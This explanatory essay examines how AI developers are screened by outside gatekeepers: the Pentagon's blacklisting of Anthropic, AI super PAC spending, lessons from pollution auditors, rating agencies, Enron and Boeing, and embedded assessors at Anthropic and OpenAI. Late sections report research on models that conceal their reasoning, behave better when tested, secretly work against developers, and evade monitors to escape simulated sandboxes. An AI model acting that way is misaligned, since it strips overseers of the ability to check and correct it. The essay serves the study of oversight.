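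### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

Some people saw the Fable 5 order as further punishment for Anthropic, because the same administration had tried to stop the company from doing business with the government four months earlier. That earlier dispute began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

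Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for how AI would change surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its restrictions or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also suggested he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

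Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

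The Pentagon had some basis for its concern. Its software suppliers could in principle disable a system during an operation, and Michael's memo cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how a contractor was using Claude in a military operation. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon could still worry about later versions, because it would have to replace its models regularly and Anthropic would decide how to train the new ones.

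Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions, partly because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27, dealt with the narrower law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI and denied it a fair chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers, but not that it could ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

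On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that they made no difference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so it would not do work the military needed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

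Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a company that openly enforced limits on how customers used its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the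 case as ongoing in mid-November.

Anthropic was able to challenge the designation and won part of what it wanted. An early injunction from Lin's court prevented much of the damage. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict. Judges will probably defer to a gatekeeper that invokes national security, at least at first.

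Anthropic received the designation because it refused two uses it considered unsafe, not because it was reckless. A less cautious company would have signed the contract. Even people who think the Pentagon was right about the contract should worry about the incentive this creates, because other developers have now seen that they can lose far more than the sale if they refuse a customer on safety grounds.

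This does not show that the Fable 5 order was also retaliation. Amazon and several other companies, which had no obvious part in the quarrel with the Pentagon, raised the alarm about Fable 5. The White House had held friendly talks with Amodei in April about using Mythos, and the Commerce Department restored access once Anthropic had made changes. A genuine security scare, handled by officials who already distrusted the company, would explain most of what happened. But a regulator that has recently punished a company for its opinions will struggle to convince people that its next action is impartial.

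### Who chooses the regulators?

The president nominated Lutnick and Hegseth, and Congress decides what powers such officials have. Presidents and members of Congress must usually win a party primary to get elected. Party leaders no longer control who becomes their party's nominee, and they have few ways to keep outside money from influencing primaries. People in the AI industry have begun to spend heavily on these races.

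The best-known group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, meaning it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one set of national AI rules instead of separate state laws, and it supports or opposes candidates of both parties on that basis.

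In November 2025 the super PAC chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state assemblyman who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. Bores was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, in a district so heavily Democratic that the winner of the June 2026 primary was almost certain to win the general election. By February 2026 the super PAC's network had spent more than $1 million on advertising against him.

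The advertisements contained little about AI safety and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that helps the government enforce immigration law. Bores says he left because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, is a founder of Palantir. The group presumably doubted that Manhattan Democrats would reject a candidate for regulating AI companies, so it looked for something they would dislike.

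Anthropic funded the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and an affiliated super PAC began a $450,000 campaign for Bores. Anthropic too is a frontier developer helping to choose the people who will regulate it. Meta also set up political groups to spend on state elections.

The evidence supports only parts of the claim that weak parties let AI companies pick their regulators. The weakness of parties is well established. A candidate no longer needs party leaders' permission to run, and a super PAC does not need it to attack a candidate. Campaigning in a safe seat's primary is also cheap, because relatively few people vote.

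There is less evidence that the money decides who wins. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising persuaded almost nobody in general elections. The effect was larger in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels, so it is plausible that the spending matters. But a single race such as Bores's is poor evidence either way, because he had several well-known opponents and the attacks gave him publicity and a reason to ask supporters for money.

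Outside spending might also work by frightening other politicians. In 2024 a cryptocurrency super PAC called Fairshake, whose methods Leading the Future copied, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. She lost, but she was already trailing in the polls. The next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Members may have feared being targeted as Porter was, or they may have liked the bill. An AI super PAC could likewise deter legislators from writing safety bills without defeating anyone, and nobody could count the bills it deterred.

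Stronger parties might not solve this, because party leaders need donations too, and an industry might find it easier to win over a dozen leaders than thousands of primary voters. In New York, the governor weakened the RAISE Act after industry groups lobbied against it, months before Bores's primary.

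## What makes a gatekeeper hold?

Factories, borrowers and aircraft makers pressured their inspectors long before AI companies began spending on elections. Researchers have studied when inspectors give in, and in one case they randomly assigned rule changes to test what would help inspectors resist.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories likely to pollute heavily to have a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the state regulator. The court tried to keep auditors honest by barring firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

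Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories to follow new rules:

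- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not change it.
- Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

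The researchers also sent engineers to some factories that were still under the old rules. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for readings far above the limit. The auditors could not shut a factory down themselves, but their reports mattered because the regulator had the power to punish and was prepared to act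 on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory can bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and auditors with a reputation for leniency still win business if factories choose who audits them. The higher fee probably would not have worked alone, since an auditor who started taking proper measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more and earned only about 21,000 more.

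The new rules did not get every factory to file an audit. In the first year, more than a quarter of factories in both groups filed none, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that the rules covered them, but others took the risk of being closed.

### Shopping for a good rating

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

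The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In their model, a borrower can get several ratings and publish only the best. If each agency makes random errors that average zero, a single rating is right on average, but the highest of three is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of those errors, and the highest of ten by about 1.5.

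Rating agencies make only tiny errors on a simple bond, so the borrower gains little by shopping around for a rating. When a security is complicated, the errors are large and shopping around biases the published ratings much more, at least if investors don't allow for the ratings they never see. More competition between agencies increases the bias. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors order the ratings would reduce it, but that the market for ratings might then collapse.

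An AI model is much harder to assess than a mortgage security, so honest assessors could disagree widely about it. A developer that could consult three assessors and hire the most lenient would look safer than it was. The FRONTIER Act would let developers do this with IVOs.

Payment can also bias a gatekeeper's judgement. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more for companies where the borrower-paid agency had more business to lose. Those companies may differ in other ways too, but the pattern is consistent with fees influencing ratings.

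### Enron's auditors

According to the standard theory, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen should have refused to approve the accounts of Enron, an energy company. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and Andersen's reputation was worth far more than that. Andersen approved the accounts anyway, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, explained in *Understanding Enron* (2002) why the theory failed. Andersen had thousands of clients, but the partner in charge of Enron's audit depended on Enron alone. More than half of what Enron paid Andersen was for consulting and other non-audit work. A company has to disclose firing its auditor, but it can quietly punish a strict one by buying less consulting. In early 2001 Andersen also took one of its own accounting experts off its Enron work after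 Enron complained about him, so Enron had some say over who inspected it.

Coffee also blamed weaker liability, because in the 1990s the Supreme Court and Congress made it much harder for investors to sue auditors. Companies corrected their past accounts about 49 times a year between 1990 and 1997, but 156 times in 2000. His other explanation was that investors in a booming stock market stop caring whether gatekeepers do their job. Both changes happened in the same decade, so the figures can't separate their effects. The case for personal liability is therefore plausible, but weaker than the case for the Gujarat reforms.

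The boom also affected other gatekeepers. In October 2001, 16 of the 17 stock analysts covering Enron still recommended its shares, and the main rating agencies called its debt safe until four days before it went bankrupt. They all relied on the same false accounts, and most worked for firms that earned money from Enron or hoped to.

### Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out many of its safety checks. Boeing selected and paid the people who did this for the 737 MAX. The arrangement was not obviously foolish, because they understood the aircraft better than most officials could, and American flying had become extremely safe during decades of such delegation.

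But the MAX had new software that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. A 2020 House Transportation Committee report found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported feeling undue pressure.

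The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Grounding the MAX would have cost Boeing and the airlines billions of dollars. The FAA did not order it until three days after the second crash, when most other countries already had. A gatekeeper whose only power is drastic may hesitate to use it. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested were much easier to impose.

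These cases support six design features, though not equally well.

| Feature | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't choose its inspector | Gujarat; the rating model | Strong, but Gujarat tested it along with other changes |
| Pay doesn't depend on the verdict | Gujarat; Strobl and Xia | Strong, with the same limitation |
| Someone else repeats some of the checks | Gujarat | Strong for things that are easy to measure |
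| Inspectors are personally liable for bad work | Coffee's account of the 1990s | Weak, because a boom happened at the same time |
| Refusing costs little | The FAA's delay over the MAX | One case |
| Gatekeepers don't share a cause of failure | The analysts and agencies that missed Enron | One case, supported by the arithmetic of shared failure |

### Outside assessors move in

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

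Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees got Anthropic equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove some of their content.

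METR's first report from inside Anthropic, published in November, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year for one person, and included about fifteen interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for much of the argument.

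OpenAI's programme began in mid-November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

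| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the developer can have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
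| Can the assessor reveal that this happened? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Under the rule about internal-only models, Transluce could study such a model but could not tell the public what it found. This is a serious gap, because the main cause of the Hugging Face attack was a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI also restricts conversations with its staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researcher Sydney Von Arx's complaint that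 none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

OpenAI can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but for other findings it mainly gives the company time to prepare its defence.

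### Would the assessors pass Gujarat's test?

The developers choose their assessors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff, although it is supposed to screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The new assessors are more financially independent than Andersen was. METR took no money from Anthropic and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. But an assessor's work and reputation can depend on access, and a company might not invite a harsh assessor back. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the least independent of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more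 than $5 billion.

METR has nevertheless reported unfavorable findings about the companies it reviews, which Gujarat's auditors rarely did under the old rules. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned changes in response. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

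Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is still far from real oversight. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. METR also assesses OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods or social circle could affect the screening of both OpenAI and Anthropic, much as the same false accounts misled everyone who judged Enron.

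Like Gujarat's auditors, assessors cannot stop what they examine, so their findings need to reach someone who can. Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Transluce can also bring the committee disputes about access. This is probably the best part of OpenAI's arrangement, because it gives a part-time committee a source of information that does not report to the chief executive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

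Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. No American law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep hosting assessors, and OpenAI's pilots end within months unless it agrees to more. A developer with something to hide would have the most reason to end the access, though ending it suddenly would warn investors and regulators. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and clear routes for raising alarms.

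Following the Gujarat reforms, a public body could go further by keeping a list of qualified assessors, assigning them to developers at random and paying them from a fee on the whole industry. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests without notice. This would need a law, and there may be too few qualified people at first for the assignment to be very random. In Gujarat, an engineer could repeat a test by taking another sample from the same pipe. Repeating a test on an AI model is harder because the results can change with the wording of the test.

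### When the inspector can't see

Timing limits what assessors can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models would have come too late to catch the Hugging Face incident. Models may also detect a test and behave better than usual during it. Gujarat's factories had a similar advantage because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day.

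Surprise visits solved that problem, but AI assessors may be losing the ability to tell what the models they inspect are doing. Much monitoring relies on reading models' written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that newer models can do harder tasks without writing down any reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to.

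The institute also told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. Recent models got past the monitor more often than older ones. Because the models were told to escape, the test measures what they can do and doesn't show that they would try it unprompted. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

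The new assessors rely partly on models' written reasoning. One of the four claims that Apollo will test at OpenAI is that reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable, and Transluce negotiated access to models' raw reasoning. The test and the access are both less useful if the next model does not write out its reasoning. Better rules about pay and appointment cannot solve this, because an independent assessor with unlimited access would have the same problem. A regulator could still refuse a new model unless its developer shows that it is at least as easy to monitor as the last.

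### What strict screening costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback, and it can affect safety work too. For two weeks, the order against Fable 5 also cut off access to Mythos 5 for organisations that were using it to protect their own systems.

Screening also tends to protect companies that are already large. A $5 million assessment is 0.1% of the annual budget for a developer that spends $5 billion, but 10% for one that spends $50 million. Exempting developers that spend little on AI would reduce this advantage.

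Gatekeepers can become protected incumbents. In the 1970s US regulators began to give official weight to the ratings of a few recognised agencies, and the three largest still issue more than 90% of ratings. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four big accounting firms, so a government that wants to punish one of them has to consider who would audit that firm's clients. The same problem could arise quickly in AI because there are so few capable assessors.

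Inspectors who hope for a job at the company they inspect may be lenient with it, and AI companies can pay far more than nonprofits or governments. OpenAI's protocols include the usual remedies, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But a long ban on changing jobs will put off some of the few people qualified to do the work.

Officials can also misuse a screen, as the Pentagon arguably did when it blacklisted Anthropic. Assigning assessors at random would help here too, because officials could not pick one who would reach the verdict they want. Whoever keeps the list of assessors and sets their fee would still have some influence. The assessors are also unelected, so the democratic objection to party screening applies to them, though less strongly.

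### Protection that needs no gatekeeper

Some measures don't require anyone to judge a developer in advance. Under strict liability, which US courts already apply to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A court would not have to decide what a competent developer should have known. The developer has the best information about its own models and would have a reason to use it.

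Liability is limited because a company can't pay damages greater than it is worth. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe in advance, by adding extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one was possible. Suppose a careless practice causes 100 accidents costing $10 million each for every catastrophe costing $500 billion. Adding $5 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the developer pay for the whole risk, probably before the catastrophe happened.

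But someone has to estimate the 100-to-one ratio, which is at least as hard as judging whether a model is safe. A developer might also go bankrupt after two or three such accidents and never pay for the rest of the risk. Victims would also have to prove which model harmed them, which may be impossible if an attacker used an altered copy of an open-weight model on a private computer. Strict liability therefore works best for harms that are frequent and traceable.

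Society can also prepare for dangerous models, no matter who builds them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling what developers build becomes harder as a given AI capability becomes cheaper to develop and more people acquire it. It recommends measures to avoid, defend against and repair the harm. These could include fixing software flaws, keeping backups and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Such measures would help against a reckless American developer, a foreign one or a criminal with a downloaded model. They would help much less against an AI system that its developer could no longer control.

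Preparation can fail through neglect as easily as screening can. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of NHS trusts in England, where many computers still lacked the fix. Delaying the release of a model that is good at finding such flaws protects people only if somebody uses the time to install the fixes.
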